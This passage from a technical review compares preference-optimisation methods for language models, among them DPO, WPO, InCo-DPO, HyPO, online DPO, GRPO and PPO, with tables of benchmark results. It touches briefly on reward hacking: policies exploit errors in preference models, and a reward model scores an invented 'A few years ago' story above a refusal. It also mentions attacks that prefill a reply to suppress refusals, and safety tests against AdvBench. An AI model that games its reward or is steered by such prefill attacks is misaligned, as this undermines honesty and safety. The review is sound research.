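| Low quality | 0% | 25.8% | 79.3 | 56.1 |
| Low quality | 10% | 27.7% | 80.0 | 56.2 |
| Low quality | 20% | 27.4% | 79.6 | 56.2 |

The on-policy responses added almost five points when the chosen responses were good and less than two when they were poor. Pan and colleagues conclude that on-policy data strengthens good training data but can't make up for bad chosen responses.

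This fits their broader claim that the quality of the chosen responses has the largest effect on the result. When they kept the worst UltraFeedback response as the rejected one, improving the chosen response from low quality to the best available raised the win rate from 25.8% to 36.5%. When they kept the best response as the chosen one and varied the rejected one, the win rate stayed between 33.6% and 36.5%.

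But self-generated rejected responses raised the win rate to 39.4%, more than any outside rejected response did, so whether the model wrote a rejected response itself may matter more than how bad the response is. *WPO* (Zhou, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) similarly reports that on-policy data matters more for rejected responses than for chosen ones.

Pan and colleagues kept on-policy data to at most 20% because earlier work had linked larger shares to unstable training. Li and Khashabi got their best results with a 50% share, but they mixed in on-policy chosen responses as well.

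Pan and colleagues also show what happens when the outside chosen responses stay fixed and the current model writes every rejected response. DPO then behaves much like SFT on the chosen responses. Early in training, the loss gives every pair a weight of about one half, so the chosen responses become more likely, as in SFT. The push against the rejected responses nearly cancels out. The model writes each response in proportion to its probability, and pushing down everything it writes equally changes nothing, because the probabilities must still add up to one. A small correction remains, which acts as a KL penalty:

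gradient of the DPO loss ≈ (β/2) · gradient of [SFT loss + (β/2) · KL(π‖π_ref)]

The experimental results are consistent with the formula. When the chosen responses were the best ones from UltraFeedback, this version of DPO reached a win rate of 37.6%, compared with 35.8% for SFT. With responses from the Open Assistant 2 dataset, DPO reached 19.0% and SFT 18.7%.

The approximation requires fresh rejected responses throughout training and small margins between the two responses in each pair. Developers who sample the rejected responses only once, before training, can't rely on it for long.

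### Learning to recognise the author

A model trained with DPO can reduce its loss by learning any consistent difference between the chosen and rejected responses. If GPT-4o wrote every chosen response and the model in training wrote every rejected one, GPT-4o's writing style distinguishes the two responses in every pair, while safety may distinguish them in only some. Making GPT-4o's style more likely therefore lowers the model's loss on all the pairs, even if it learns nothing about safety.

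When the responses are long, a small lead for the preferred response on each token is enough to remove most of the pair's weight in the gradient. Style affects nearly every sentence, so it can produce such a lead quickly, and the model then learns little more from the pair.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *More is Less*, found signs of this in safety training. They applied SFT and then DPO to six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The DPO training used 10,000 prompts from the SafeRLHF dataset, with pairs from seven sources. They tested the models on harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark and counted an attack as successful if GPT-4o gave the response its worst harm rating. The table shows averages over the six models.

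| Chosen response | Rejected response | How the better response was identified | Successful attacks | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own, best of several | Model's own, worst of several | Reward model | 14% | 1–29% |
| Best from 11 models | Worst from 11 models | Reward model | 22% | 4–39% |
| SafeRLHF's preferred response | SafeRLHF's other response | People | 26% | 4–41% |
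| Best from six models of similar size | Worst from the same six | Reward model | 28% | 3–45% |
| GPT-4o | Model's own | Assumed from the author | 54% | 30–66% |
| Larger open model | Model's own | Assumed from the author | 55% | 33–69% |
| SafeRLHF's preferred response | Model's own | Assumed from the source | 57% | 31–69% |

The three arrangements that always preferred an outside response to the model's own were by far the worst. When GPT-4o wrote the chosen responses, the training loss fell to nearly zero within a few steps, whereas it fell slowly when both responses in each pair came from the model. A simple linear classifier could also separate GPT-4o's responses from the model's own with almost no overlap.

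Across all the models and sources, training on pairs that were moderately easy to separate produced the safest models. Wang and colleagues suggest that very easy pairs teach superficial features and that very hard pairs may contain too little information about safety.

They also tried to find which superficial feature was responsible. Training on pairs that combined SafeRLHF's preferred responses with the model's own gave an attack success rate of 51%. The rate was 49% after they matched the average lengths, 60% after they removed stray formatting, and 53% after they kept only pairs whose two responses were equally relevant. With 100 test requests, each rate has a standard error of about 5 points, so none of these changes clearly helped. The model may have used several features together, or a subtler one.

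The size of the gap can't be attributed only to who wrote the responses, because the labelling method also changed. A reward model compared the responses in the best arrangement, but in the three worst, nobody checked that the outside response was safer. If the model had refused a request and the outside response had partly complied, the pair trained the model to prefer the less safe response.

The comparison is fairer among the three sources that used a reward model. The model's own pairs gave the lowest attack success rate for all six models, but their average advantage over the 11-model pool was only 8 points. A keyword-based measure of attack success reversed the order, with 36% for the 11-model pool and 54% for the model's own pairs. Keyword matching is cruder, because a harmless answer may lack the expected words, but the disagreement makes the advantage of self-generated pairs less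 certain. By the keyword measure, all three arrangements that assumed the outside response was better had rates between 77% and 86%.

Razin and colleagues had found nearly the opposite, that self-generated pairs weakened refusals and outside pairs did not. The starting models may explain the difference, because Razin and colleagues' models already refused most requests. If Wang and colleagues' models refused less consistently, their pairs would more often have contrasted a safe response with a harmful one. Comparing the proportion of pairs with two refusals in each experiment would help to settle this.

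Wang and colleagues found little difference between the sources on general benchmarks. For each model, the average score on five tests of knowledge and reasoning varied by at most two percentage points. However, these tests are multiple-choice, so they would miss many changes in how a model writes.

Pairs with one response from each source aren't always harmful. They helped in Ai2's Tulu 3 experiment, where GPT-4o rated every response. Before training, a developer can check for the problem by testing how easily a simple classifier separates the chosen responses from the rejected ones.

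### Borrowing only the opening of an answer

*InCo-DPO* combines off-policy and on-policy text within each response. A stronger model, usually Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, writes the first few tokens, and the model in training writes the rest. The researchers sampled five responses per prompt this way and used a reward model to choose the best and worst for each pair. Both responses in a pair come from the same two models, so the model in training can't reduce the loss by learning to tell which model wrote which response.

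They had observed that the start of a response predicts its quality. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the reward for the first 100 tokens had a 0.81 correlation with the reward for the whole response. In one example, the model declined to answer a prompt about a specific event. When the stronger model supplied the opening "A few years ago", the original model described an event in detail, and the response received a higher reward.

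| Model | Prompts | Qwen's pairs | Model's own pairs | Qwen's opening, model's continuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | UltraFeedback | 46.9% | 48.1% | 50.6% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | UltraFeedback | 65.8% | 68.4% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | Infinity-Preference | 67.4% | 67.7% | 72.7% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | HelpSteer2 | 53.0% | 56.7% | 64.0% |

The borrowed openings gave higher length-controlled win rates than either source alone, and openings of 2 to 10 tokens worked best. For Gemma, they raised the average reward from 0.147 to 0.150, close to the 0.151 of responses written entirely by Qwen, and the responses stayed nearly as typical of Gemma as those it wrote entirely itself. With longer openings, the reward improved little and then declined, and the responses became less typical of the model.

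Openings from a stronger model can help even when its complete responses are poor training data. Training Gemma on pairs from Athene-70B gave a win rate of 57.2%, eleven points below training on Gemma's own pairs. Training on Athene's openings followed by Gemma's continuations gave 70.1%.

Some of the advantage may come from unequal tuning. The researchers searched for the best learning rate and prefix length for their method, but used recommended settings from an earlier paper for the on-policy runs. The 2.5-point gain for Llama could disappear with equal tuning, though the 7.3-point gain on HelpSteer2 is harder to explain that way.

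The example above also raises a concern about honesty. A model has no personal past, so a detailed story that begins "A few years ago" may be invented, and the reward model scored it above a response that declined. Some attacks on safety-trained models similarly force the model to begin with a phrase that makes a refusal unlikely. The researchers acknowledge that their data doesn't cover safety.

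### Weighting pairs by how likely the model is to write them

Weighted Preference Optimization (WPO) keeps the off-policy pairs but changes how much each one counts. Zhou and colleagues derive it from a thought experiment in which the current model repeatedly samples pairs of responses and the developer keeps only those that already appear, with labels, in an off-policy dataset. After enough sampling, each pair would appear in proportion to π(y_w|x) · π(y_l|x). Multiplying a pair's DPO loss by this product should have the same effect without any sampling.

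In practice, the probabilities of whole responses are too small and too variable to use as weights. WPO instead uses an average over the tokens of a response:

w(x, y) = exp( average over tokens of log( π(yₜ) / Σ_v π(v)² ) )

Here π(yₜ) is the probability of the token in the response. The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and equals the average probability of a token sampled from the model. Dividing by it adjusts for how concentrated the model's distribution is. If the model splits its probability equally among ten tokens, each has a probability of 10%, but the sum is also 10%, so the ratio is 1. Each pair's loss is then multiplied by w(x, y_w) · w(x, y_l).

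According to *InCo-DPO*, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gives its own responses an average weight of 1.01 and Qwen's responses 0.60. At these averages, a pair of Qwen responses would count about a third as much as a pair of Llama's own.

Zhou and colleagues compared DPO and WPO on UltraFeedback pairs and on a "hybrid" dataset that also includes the model's own responses. They report length-controlled win rates averaged over five training runs.

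| Starting model | Training data | Before training | DPO | WPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, SFT version | UltraFeedback | 9.5% | 20.6% | 24.4% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | UltraFeedback | 26.0% | 28.2% | 33.8% |
| Mistral-7B, SFT version | Hybrid | 9.5% | 37.9% | 42.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Hybrid | 26.0% | 44.2% | 45.8% |

WPO did better than DPO in all four cases, by 1.6 to 5.6 points. Switching from UltraFeedback to the hybrid data gave a much larger gain, of 12 to 18 points. But the hybrid data is a separate dataset, so its on-policy responses may not account for all of that gain.

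The derivation of WPO's weights has a gap. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows that the weights fully correct for off-policy data only if the model that generated the data gives every response the same probability. The correct weight is the current model's probability for a response divided by the generating model's probability for it, and WPO omits the divisor.

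Suppose the current model writes each of two responses 10% of the time, while the model that generated the dataset wrote one of them 20% of the time and the other 1%. The dataset will contain about 20 times as many copies of the first response as of the second. The correct weights, 0.5 and 10, cancel that imbalance. WPO gives both responses the same weight, so the imbalance remains. Calculating the correct weights requires each response's probability under the model that wrote it, which would be hard to obtain for a dataset like UltraFeedback, whose responses come from 17 models.

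Ackermann and colleagues use the full ratio to correct a reward model in RLHF, where the SFT model generated the data and its probabilities are known. Their method outperformed DPO and WPO in tests on summarisation and chat.

WPO has had mixed results in later tests. In *InCo-DPO*, Gemma-2-9B-it reached 72.3% with WPO on hybrid data and 68.4% with DPO on its own pairs. But Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached only 36.1% with WPO and 48.1% with DPO, and WPO left its score on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, below the starting model's. The hybrid data can't be the whole problem, because WPO also did much worse than DPO when both were used to train Llama on responses with borrowed openings. The researchers suspect that WPO made Llama forget earlier training. Zhou and colleagues had obtained 45.8% with the same starting model, so the result may depend on the outside responses or the training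 settings.

In the most recent test, *Does Expert Supervision Improve Text-to-Speech?*, Vu, Zhao and Wang (2026) trained two text-to-speech models, CosyVoice and GPT-SoVITS, to prefer expert speech to their own. The expert speech came from human recordings or a stronger model, Qwen3-TTS. They also tried a two-stage version inspired by *InCo-DPO*. In the first stage, the chosen response began with expert speech and the model in training continued it. The second stage used complete expert speech and new rejected responses. The table gives word error rates, the share of words that a speech recogniser gets wrong, so lower is better.

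| Model | Expert speech | Before training | DPO | WPO | Two-stage DPO | Two-stage WPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice | Recordings | 3.87% | 4.59% | 4.81% | 4.26% | 4.18% |
| CosyVoice | Qwen3-TTS | 3.87% | 3.27% | 3.22% | 4.27% | 4.29% |
| GPT-SoVITS | Recordings | 9.50% | 18.12% | 13.03% | 9.50% | 9.49% |
| GPT-SoVITS | Qwen3-TTS | 9.50% | 7.54% | 7.59% | 7.01% | 7.46% |

In ordinary training, WPO was clearly better than DPO in one case and about the same in the other three. The source of the expert speech mattered more. Both methods improved the models when that speech was synthetic and made them worse when it was recorded. The type of loss also mattered. When CosyVoice was trained with recordings, lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 raised the error rate to 29.78% for DPO and 25.57% for WPO. The error rate stayed below 3.8% at both values for two other methods, which treat the chosen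 and rejected responses separately instead of training only on the margin between them.

The two-stage results for GPT-SoVITS with recordings seem likely to reflect an evaluation error. Three of the four methods matched the starting model's error rate, speaker similarity and predicted quality to the last digit, even though training had changed the models' likelihoods.

For CosyVoice with synthetic speech, the first stage of the two-stage method worked well, but the second stage raised the error rate by about one percentage point for both DPO and WPO. The second stage changed the chosen responses, replaced the rejected ones and reset the optimiser, so Vu and colleagues can't tell which change caused the increase.

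### Limiting drift with unlabelled samples

*The Importance of Online Data* (Song et al., 2024) introduces hybrid preference optimization (HyPO), which trains on off-policy pairs with the DPO loss and adds a KL penalty computed on responses that the current model generates during training. These responses don't need preference labels.

The coverage argument for HyPO is that adding a KL penalty to DPO reduces the range of responses the off-policy data must cover. Off-policy pairs directly constrain only the responses they contain. Because the model uses the same parameters for all responses, training can also make an unrelated response much more likely without raising the loss on the pairs. To rule this out with off-policy pairs alone, the data must cover every kind of response the model might drift toward. If a KL penalty keeps the model near the reference model, the data needs to cover only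 the responses that such a model is likely to write.

The penalty has to use the model's own samples to do this, because a bad response that training has made 20 times as likely will start to appear among them. Its log-ratio to the reference model is log 20, or about 3, and HyPO lowers its probability in proportion to λ × 3, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. A response whose probability hasn't changed has a log-ratio of zero, so its penalty is zero. A good response that has become 20 times as likely is penalized just as strongly as a bad one, so λ has to balance suppressing bad responses against resisting useful changes.

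Pan and colleagues' formula has the same kind of penalty. When the chosen responses come from an outside source and the rejected ones are newly sampled from the current model, DPO already includes a small KL term, so the developer doesn't have to add one.

In Li and Khashabi's tests, HyPO beat off-policy DPO by 3.9 and 3.5 points for Tulu and by 2.3 points for Llama on HelpSteer2, but the two tied for Llama on UltraFeedback. HyPO also caused less knowledge loss. After training on UltraFeedback, Tulu's MMLU score fell by 1.5 points with HyPO and by 4.9 points with off-policy DPO, as one would expect if the penalty limits unwanted drift.

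SimpleMix beat HyPO by 1.5 to 2.9 points in the four settings. Both methods use the model's own samples, but SimpleMix also labels them and trains on the resulting pairs, so the labels probably provide a benefit beyond limiting drift. A stronger or weaker penalty in HyPO might have narrowed the gap.

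## How much of online reinforcement learning's advantage comes from the data?

Most of online reinforcement learning's advantage comes from the data, if "the data" means responses that the model writes as it trains. In the experiment that best separates the effect of the data from that of the loss, online DPO closed at least three quarters of the gap between offline DPO and GRPO, and it beat GRPO on five of seven scores. The offline pairs in that experiment also came from the model's own starting checkpoint, so the gain came from sampling new responses as the model changed. In another experiment, part of the online advantage came from the labeller.

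### Four differences at once

HyPO adds the current model's own samples to offline DPO without labelling them, whereas full online reinforcement learning labels the samples it trains on. PPO usually trains its reward model on the same kind of preference dataset that DPO uses, then uses that model to score the policy's new responses. GRPO compares each response's score with the average of its group. If three of eight answers to a maths problem are correct, and correct answers score 1 and wrong ones 0, each correct answer is 0.625 above the average and each wrong one is 0.375 below it.

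Online methods can therefore differ from offline DPO in the source of the responses, the source of the labels, the number of responses labeled, and the training loss. Researchers have compared the methods using several experimental designs, each of which changes a different set of these factors.

| Comparison | Writer of the responses | Labeller | Number of labelled responses | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
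| DPO on a fixed dataset, against PPO | Differs | Differs | Differs | Differs |
| One loss on a fixed dataset, against the same loss on fresh samples | Differs | Often differs | Often differs | Same |
| One online run's pairs in their original order, against the same pairs shuffled | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Online DPO against GRPO, with one reward model | Same | Same | Can differ | Differs |
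| One set of pairs with its original labels, against the same pairs with a reward model's labels | Same | Differs | Same | Same |

In the third row only the timing changes, meaning the point in training at which the model sees each pair.

### One loss, run online and offline

The main controlled study of the gap is *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* by Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024). They point out that an online advantage isn't obvious in RLHF, because the reward model is trained only on the same preference pairs as offline DPO. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the environment supplies true rewards that a fixed dataset lacks.

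To remove the difference in loss, they used identity preference optimization (IPO) both online and offline. PPO would not have worked for this, because its design requires the policy's own samples. Let m be the margin from DPO's loss before the multiplication by β, which is the chosen response's log-ratio to the reference model minus the rejected one's. The IPO loss for the pair is then

L = ( m − 1/(2β) )²

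DPO's loss keeps falling as m grows. IPO's loss is lowest at a target, which is 5 when β = 0.1. If the margin reaches 8, the IPO loss is 9 and training pulls the two responses back together, whereas DPO would go on pushing them apart. (Tang and colleagues print the target as β/2 in their main text. Their appendix implies 1/(2β), as Hu and colleagues also have it, and only this version fits their remark that a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.)

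IPO also implies a different reward from DPO. With unlimited data that contains every possible response, the policy that minimises the IPO loss is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) · exp( P(y beats a response from the data) / β )

Unlike DPO's ideal policy, this one depends on the policy that wrote the pairs. Suppose labellers always rank A above B and B above C, and a response counts as beating itself half the time. If the policy that wrote the pairs produces the three equally often, A beats a random response from it 83% of the time and B does so 50% of the time. If it produces C 80% of the time and the others 10% each, A wins 95% of the time and B 85%. With β = 0.1, the ideal policy's ratio of A's probability to B's is 28 times the reference model's for the first dataset and 2.7 times for the second. Tang and colleagues nevertheless expect their results to carry over to DPO, because earlier tests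 of the two losses gave similar trade-offs.

Tang and colleagues used T5, a family of Google language models, and four preference datasets: OpenAI's summarisation data, Anthropic's separate helpful and harmless dialogue sets, and side-by-side votes from Chatbot Arena. They trained an 11-billion-parameter "golden" T5 model on each dataset's original labels, used it to relabel all the pairs, and treated its preferences as the truth. For the offline runs, they trained a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online runs, they trained a separate preference model of the same size on those pairs, then used it to label new pairs from the policy at every step. Over 4,000 steps of 32 prompts each, that came to 128,000 new pairs.

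The offline policies thus learned directly from the golden labels, while the online policies learned from a smaller model's imitation of those labels. Inaccurate labels on the fixed pairs therefore can't explain why the offline policies did worse.

Tang and colleagues also used the golden model to evaluate the policies, comparing each policy's answers to 2,048 prompts with those of a fixed strong policy. They plotted the win rate against the KL divergence from the SFT model. This controls for how far each method moved the model, which could otherwise explain why one method looks better after a fixed number of steps. In every setting, the win rate first rose with the KL divergence and then fell as the policy began to exploit errors in what it was optimising.

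Online training generally won more often than offline training at the same KL divergence, and its best win rate was higher on all four datasets. The lead was large on summarisation and helpfulness and smaller on Chatbot Arena and harmlessness. Tuning probably doesn't explain the lead, because Tang and colleagues used one configuration for all the online runs but tried three learning rates, three values of β and up to 20,000 steps for the offline runs.

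### Five possible explanations

Online training might outperform offline training because the policy generates a wider range of responses than a fixed dataset contains. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved every pair from an online run and trained a fresh copy of the SFT model on them offline. Training on the pairs in their original order reproduced the online run almost exactly, because both runs started from the same weights and made the same updates. Even small mismatches, such as one or two missing batches, made the learning curves diverge.

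They then shuffled the saved pairs. Offline training on the shuffled pairs did little better than training on the original dataset, even though the responses, labels and loss were the same as in the successful online run. Coverage alone therefore doesn't explain the gap. After shuffling, the model can start training on pairs from the end of the online run, when it would almost never write such responses itself, and finish on pairs from the weak early policy. Light shuffling did no harm, which fits Noukhovitch and colleagues' finding that training tolerates slightly stale samples. On Chatbot Arena, even full shuffling came close to the online result.

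To test whether the fixed responses were too poor, Tang and colleagues had the final online policy, which won often, write both responses to every prompt, and had the golden model label them. Offline training on these better pairs for 20,000 steps barely improved on the SFT model, although in theory it should have improved on the policy that wrote the pairs. Tang and colleagues suspect that the prediction fails because the theory assumes the data could contain any response. Two answers from one strong policy may also have differed too little in quality, as happened when Geng and colleagues paired responses from a 72-billion-parameter model with responses from slightly smaller ones.

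Another possible explanation is that offline policies are worse than preference models at telling good responses from bad. Both DPO and IPO effectively train the policy as a classifier, since the sign of m indicates which response it ranks higher. The separate preference models reached 70% to 90% accuracy on their training pairs, while the offline policies peaked at about 70%. This may be because a preference model produces one number, whereas the policy's ranking depends on the probabilities of two whole texts. Tang and colleagues' preference models also read both responses together, which may have contributed to the gap.

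But among the offline policies, Tang and colleagues found almost no correlation between a policy's accuracy as a classifier and how well it wrote. The online policies ranked the dataset's pairs correctly no more than about half the time, yet they wrote better responses than the offline ones. None of the policies ranked its own samples significantly better than chance. The probability of the dataset's preferred responses fell in all the runs, most of all offline. Offline training apparently improved accuracy mainly by lowering the probability of the rejected responses even faster, while online training moved probability among responses that the policy was already likely to write.

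This experiment tests the policy's accuracy as a classifier, not the labeller's accuracy. It does not show whether online training benefits from a separate, more accurate model that labels new responses.

Tang and colleagues also tested whether the problem came from lowering the probability of rejected responses. They replaced IPO with the best-of-two loss, which fine-tunes only on the better response in each pair. Online training still did better on most datasets, but on Chatbot Arena offline training did about as well, and slightly better at high KL divergences. With this loss, training on the shuffled online pairs also closely matched the online run. When the loss only raises the probability of good responses, having the right responses seems to matter more than their order. The timing problem may be specific to losses that also lower the probability of some responses.

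Finally, they trained larger policies, with 3 and 11 billion parameters, using the same small preference model as labeller. On two of the three tasks, the larger policies trained on shuffled pairs came much closer to the online result. The gap between online training and the original fixed dataset also shrank, but more slowly, and the results on Chatbot Arena were unclear. The larger runs also used smaller batches and fewer steps, so these changes may not be due to size alone. Still, the policies in use today are usually at least as large as the biggest one in this experiment, so results from a 770-million-parameter model may exaggerate the harm from stale samples.

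### Which fixed pairs worked best

For offline data fixed in advance, closeness to the starting model mattered most. Tang and colleagues compared four sets of preference pairs, all with the same prompts and the golden model's labels.

| Writers of the two responses | Near the SFT model? | Result of offline training |
|---|---|---|
| Original dataset | Both | Hard to beat |
| SFT model, and online policy after 800 steps | One | About as good, with the order depending on the dataset |
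| Online policy after 800 steps, and after 4,000 | Neither | Clearly worse |
| Online policy after 4,000 steps, for both | Neither | Barely better than the SFT model |

The pairs in the third row contrast a weaker policy with a much stronger one, but this didn't make up for their distance from the SFT model. Delta learning, in which two outside models of different ability supply the pairs, relies on such a contrast making up for the distance. Geng and colleagues started from much larger models, and their chosen responses were often no better than what the model already wrote, so distance may have been less of a problem.

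The first row is important for interpreting the whole study. Before any preference training, Tang and colleagues had fine-tuned the SFT model on both responses in every pair from all four datasets, making about three to four passes for the 770-million-parameter model. They therefore treat the original dataset as roughly equivalent to pairs of SFT samples. This makes their "offline" condition close to what Li and Khashabi would call on-policy data, so the online lead mostly reflects the advantage of sampling from the policy as it changes rather than from the starting policy. Tang and colleagues didn't test pairs from unfamiliar models, such as the ones in UltraFeedback. The 11-billion-parameter policy had only about half a pass of SFT, so its offline data was probably less familiar.

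### PPO against DPO on the same preferences

Most claims that reinforcement learning beats DPO come from comparisons that change both the algorithm and the data. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found that PPO outperformed DPO on every task they tested, from dialogue to competitive programming. They also found that, to do well, PPO needed large batches, rescaled estimates of how much better than expected each response was, and a reference model that slowly follows the policy. Some of PPO's lead therefore depended on engineering choices unrelated to where the responses came from.

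"Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment? A Comprehensive Study" proves that any policy PPO could reach from a preference dataset also minimises the DPO loss, but that DPO has other solutions PPO would not reach. It illustrates this with an example that has three possible responses.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| A policy that minimises the DPO loss | 10% | 0% | 90% |
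| PPO's policy | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The dataset contains one comparison, in which response 1 beats response 2. The DPO loss reaches its minimum when response 2 has zero probability, whatever the probability of response 3. PPO's KL penalty rules out response 3 because the reference model never generates it.

The theorem describes which policies minimise the loss, but training may never reach the bad ones. In the four-response example from the section on authorship, training on one pair left the ratio between the probabilities of the other two responses unchanged. PPO is also less safe than the example suggests, because real models never give a response a probability of exactly zero. If the reference model wrote response 3 in 0.1% of cases and the reward model overrated it by one point, then with β = 0.1 PPO's target policy would write it about 98% of the time. Xu and colleagues agree that a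 learned reward model can fail in this way outside its training data.

In a small simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, the probability of one response outside the preference data rose from 11% to 23% under DPO, while PPO kept such responses rare. PPO's protection came from computing the KL penalty on its own samples. A developer can get that part of the advantage without labelling anything, as HyPO does. On the safety dataset SafeRLHF, Xu and colleagues improved DPO by reducing the mismatch between the model's outputs and the preference data. Both results suggest data explains some of PPO's lead, but neither measures how much.

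In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) found much smaller differences. They trained Tulu 2 13B with DPO and with PPO on the same five preference datasets and averaged the scores across 11 benchmarks. The starting model scored 56.8.

| Preference data | DPO | PPO | PPO's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 0.6 |
| Chatbot Arena (2023) | 54.7 | 55.9 | 1.2 |
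| Anthropic dialogues | 57.8 | 57.9 | 0.1 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 0.3 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 1.2 |

PPO scored 0.7 points higher than DPO on average. It was 2.9 points ahead in coding, 2.3 in safety and 1.3 in reasoning, but 2.5 points behind in truthfulness and about level in factual knowledge. PPO-trained models were much more likely to write out their reasoning on maths problems, which may explain some of their lead there. DPO on the best of 14 datasets scored 9.5 points higher than DPO on the worst, so a developer could gain far more by choosing good preference data than by switching to online training.

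The 0.7-point difference combines the effects of fresh responses, a reward model's labels, more labelled responses and a new loss. Fresh responses alone could account for more than 0.7 points only if one of the other changes hurt performance. A further experiment shows that the choice of reward model matters mainly in maths. When Ivison and colleagues replaced the 13-billion-parameter reward model with a 70-billion-parameter one trained on the same UltraFeedback data, PPO's accuracy on GSM8K rose from 53.0 to 58.0, but the overall average rose only from 62.2 to 62.8. Training the smaller reward model on more datasets raised its score on a benchmark of reward models from 61.0 to 79.8, yet the policy trained with it got slightly worse.

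Newer comparisons often have the same problem. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) tests offline DPO and online GRPO on a model that adjusts sound settings in conversation. It reports that with a low β, DPO stopped keeping to the required output format on unfamiliar test prompts, while GRPO kept to it. But GRPO also received a reward of −1 each time its output broke the rules, and DPO learned only from the pairs it was given. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether GRPO's own samples or the explicit penalty made the difference.

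### Online DPO against GRPO

One way to separate the effect of the data from that of the algorithm is to keep DPO's loss but give it the fresh samples that reinforcement learning gets. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Meta did this with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. A separate copy of the model generated all the responses. Depending on the run, the researchers updated this copy to match the model in training at every step (online DPO), every 5, 10 or 100 steps, or never (offline DPO). They also trained with GRPO, updating the copy at every step.

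For maths, a program checked each final answer against the known one, and each DPO pair consisted of a random correct answer and a random wrong one. For general instructions, the reward model Athene-RM-8B scored the responses, and each pair consisted of the best and the worst. Within each task, all the methods used the same labeller, and their first samples came from the same model.

| Test | Before training | Offline DPO | Online DPO | GRPO | Share of GRPO's lead over offline DPO that online DPO recovers |
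|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 | 47.4 | 53.7 | 58.7 | 58.1 | 114% |
| NuminaMath | 33.9 | 36.4 | 39.6 | 38.8 | 133% |
| AMC23 | 23.7 | 28.8 | 32.9 | 33.6 | 85% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, judged by GPT-4 Turbo | 27.3 | 53.2 | 83.1 | 75.2 | 136% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, judged by GPT-4o | 21.3 | 38.3 | 60.1 | 55.0 | 131% |
| Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4 Turbo | 32.0 | 39.4 | 62.8 | 59.1 | 119% |
| Arena-Hard, judged by GPT-4o | 27.8 | 38.2 | 50.4 | 54.3 | 76% |

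A share above 100% means that online DPO beat GRPO. The differences on the maths tests are within the standard errors, which reach 5 points on AMC23, but the large gains on general instructions exceed them. Offline DPO, which trained on pairs from the starting model, achieved about half of online DPO's total improvement on AlpacaEval. Updating the copy of the model that generates responses every 5 or 10 steps worked nearly as well as updating it at every step. An interval of 100 steps also worked nearly as well on maths, but it made training unstable on general instructions.

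Lanchantin and colleagues also tested whether GRPO benefits from learning from the whole group of responses. They averaged the DPO loss over every combination of a correct and a wrong answer, so a group with three correct and five wrong answers gave 15 pairs instead of one. On maths, neither this change nor adding the GRPO loss to it affected performance much. With fresh samples and the same labeller, the number of responses used and the choice of loss seem to have mattered little.

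*Humanline* (2025) is more cautious and says online DPO closes much of the gap with PPO, but not all of it. It relies on 2024 studies, including the one by Guo and colleagues. Ordinary differences in tuning are large enough to explain the disagreement. GRPO is also sensitive to its settings, and a better-tuned GRPO might have outperformed online DPO in Lanchantin and colleagues' tests.

Two features of the experiment could make fresh samples look more valuable than they are. On general instructions, training ran for 1,500 steps on 1,000 prompts, with a full pass every 32 steps, so each prompt was used about 47 times. If the offline run reused the same pairs on every pass, some of its deficit would come from overfitting. Some of the DPO runs also updated the reference model along with the generating copy, so the loss no longer measured change from the starting model and the policy could drift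 much further from it. Plotting scores against KL divergence, as Tang and colleagues did, would show how much of the 30-point gap on AlpacaEval came from this extra drift.

On general instructions, the online models' responses also grew longer during training because the reward model gave longer responses higher scores. The length-controlled win rate corrects for length, and Lanchantin and colleagues chose the checkpoint using a length-adjusted reward. However, the reward model and the judges may share other biases.

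### How much the labeller explains

Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026), in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, argue that earlier studies credited fresh samples with an effect of the reward model. They trained a reward model and a DPO policy from the same copy of Pythia-2.8B on the same 4,700 Anthropic dialogues. A larger "golden" reward model, built on Mistral-7B, supplied the preferences and scored the results. The trained reward model matched the golden preferences better than the DPO policy did and was better at picking the best and worst of up to 16 new responses.

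They attribute this to how the two models produce a score. The reward model uses one small layer to turn its internal representation into a single number. The DPO policy's implied reward sums changes in log-probability over every token, which makes it flexible enough to memorise noise. When Zhang, Zhou and Cai flipped labels at random, the DPO-style model learned the meaningless labels completely, while the reward model's accuracy stayed at chance.

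They then built a method that uses the reward model without generating new responses. Distilled Preference Probability Policy Optimization (DP3O) keeps the fixed pairs and the DPO loss but replaces the label "this one is better" with a probability. If the reward model gives the preferred response a 70% chance of winning and the method weights the original label and the reward model equally, the target is 85%. Training stops widening the margin between the two responses once the policy's implied probability reaches 85%, whereas with ordinary labels it keeps widening the margin indefinitely.

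The comparison with iterative DPO used three rounds. In each round, the current policy generated eight responses to each of a third of the prompts, and the reward model selected the best and worst. The win rates below average the comparisons with the starting model's responses and with the dataset's preferred ones. Zhang, Zhou and Cai also repeated the experiment with noise in the preferences. At 30% noise, a response that should win 90% of the time wins 66%, and at 45% noise it wins 54%.

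| Method | Responses | Labels | No noise | 30% noise | 45% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Fixed | Original | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| DP3O | Fixed | Original and reward model | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
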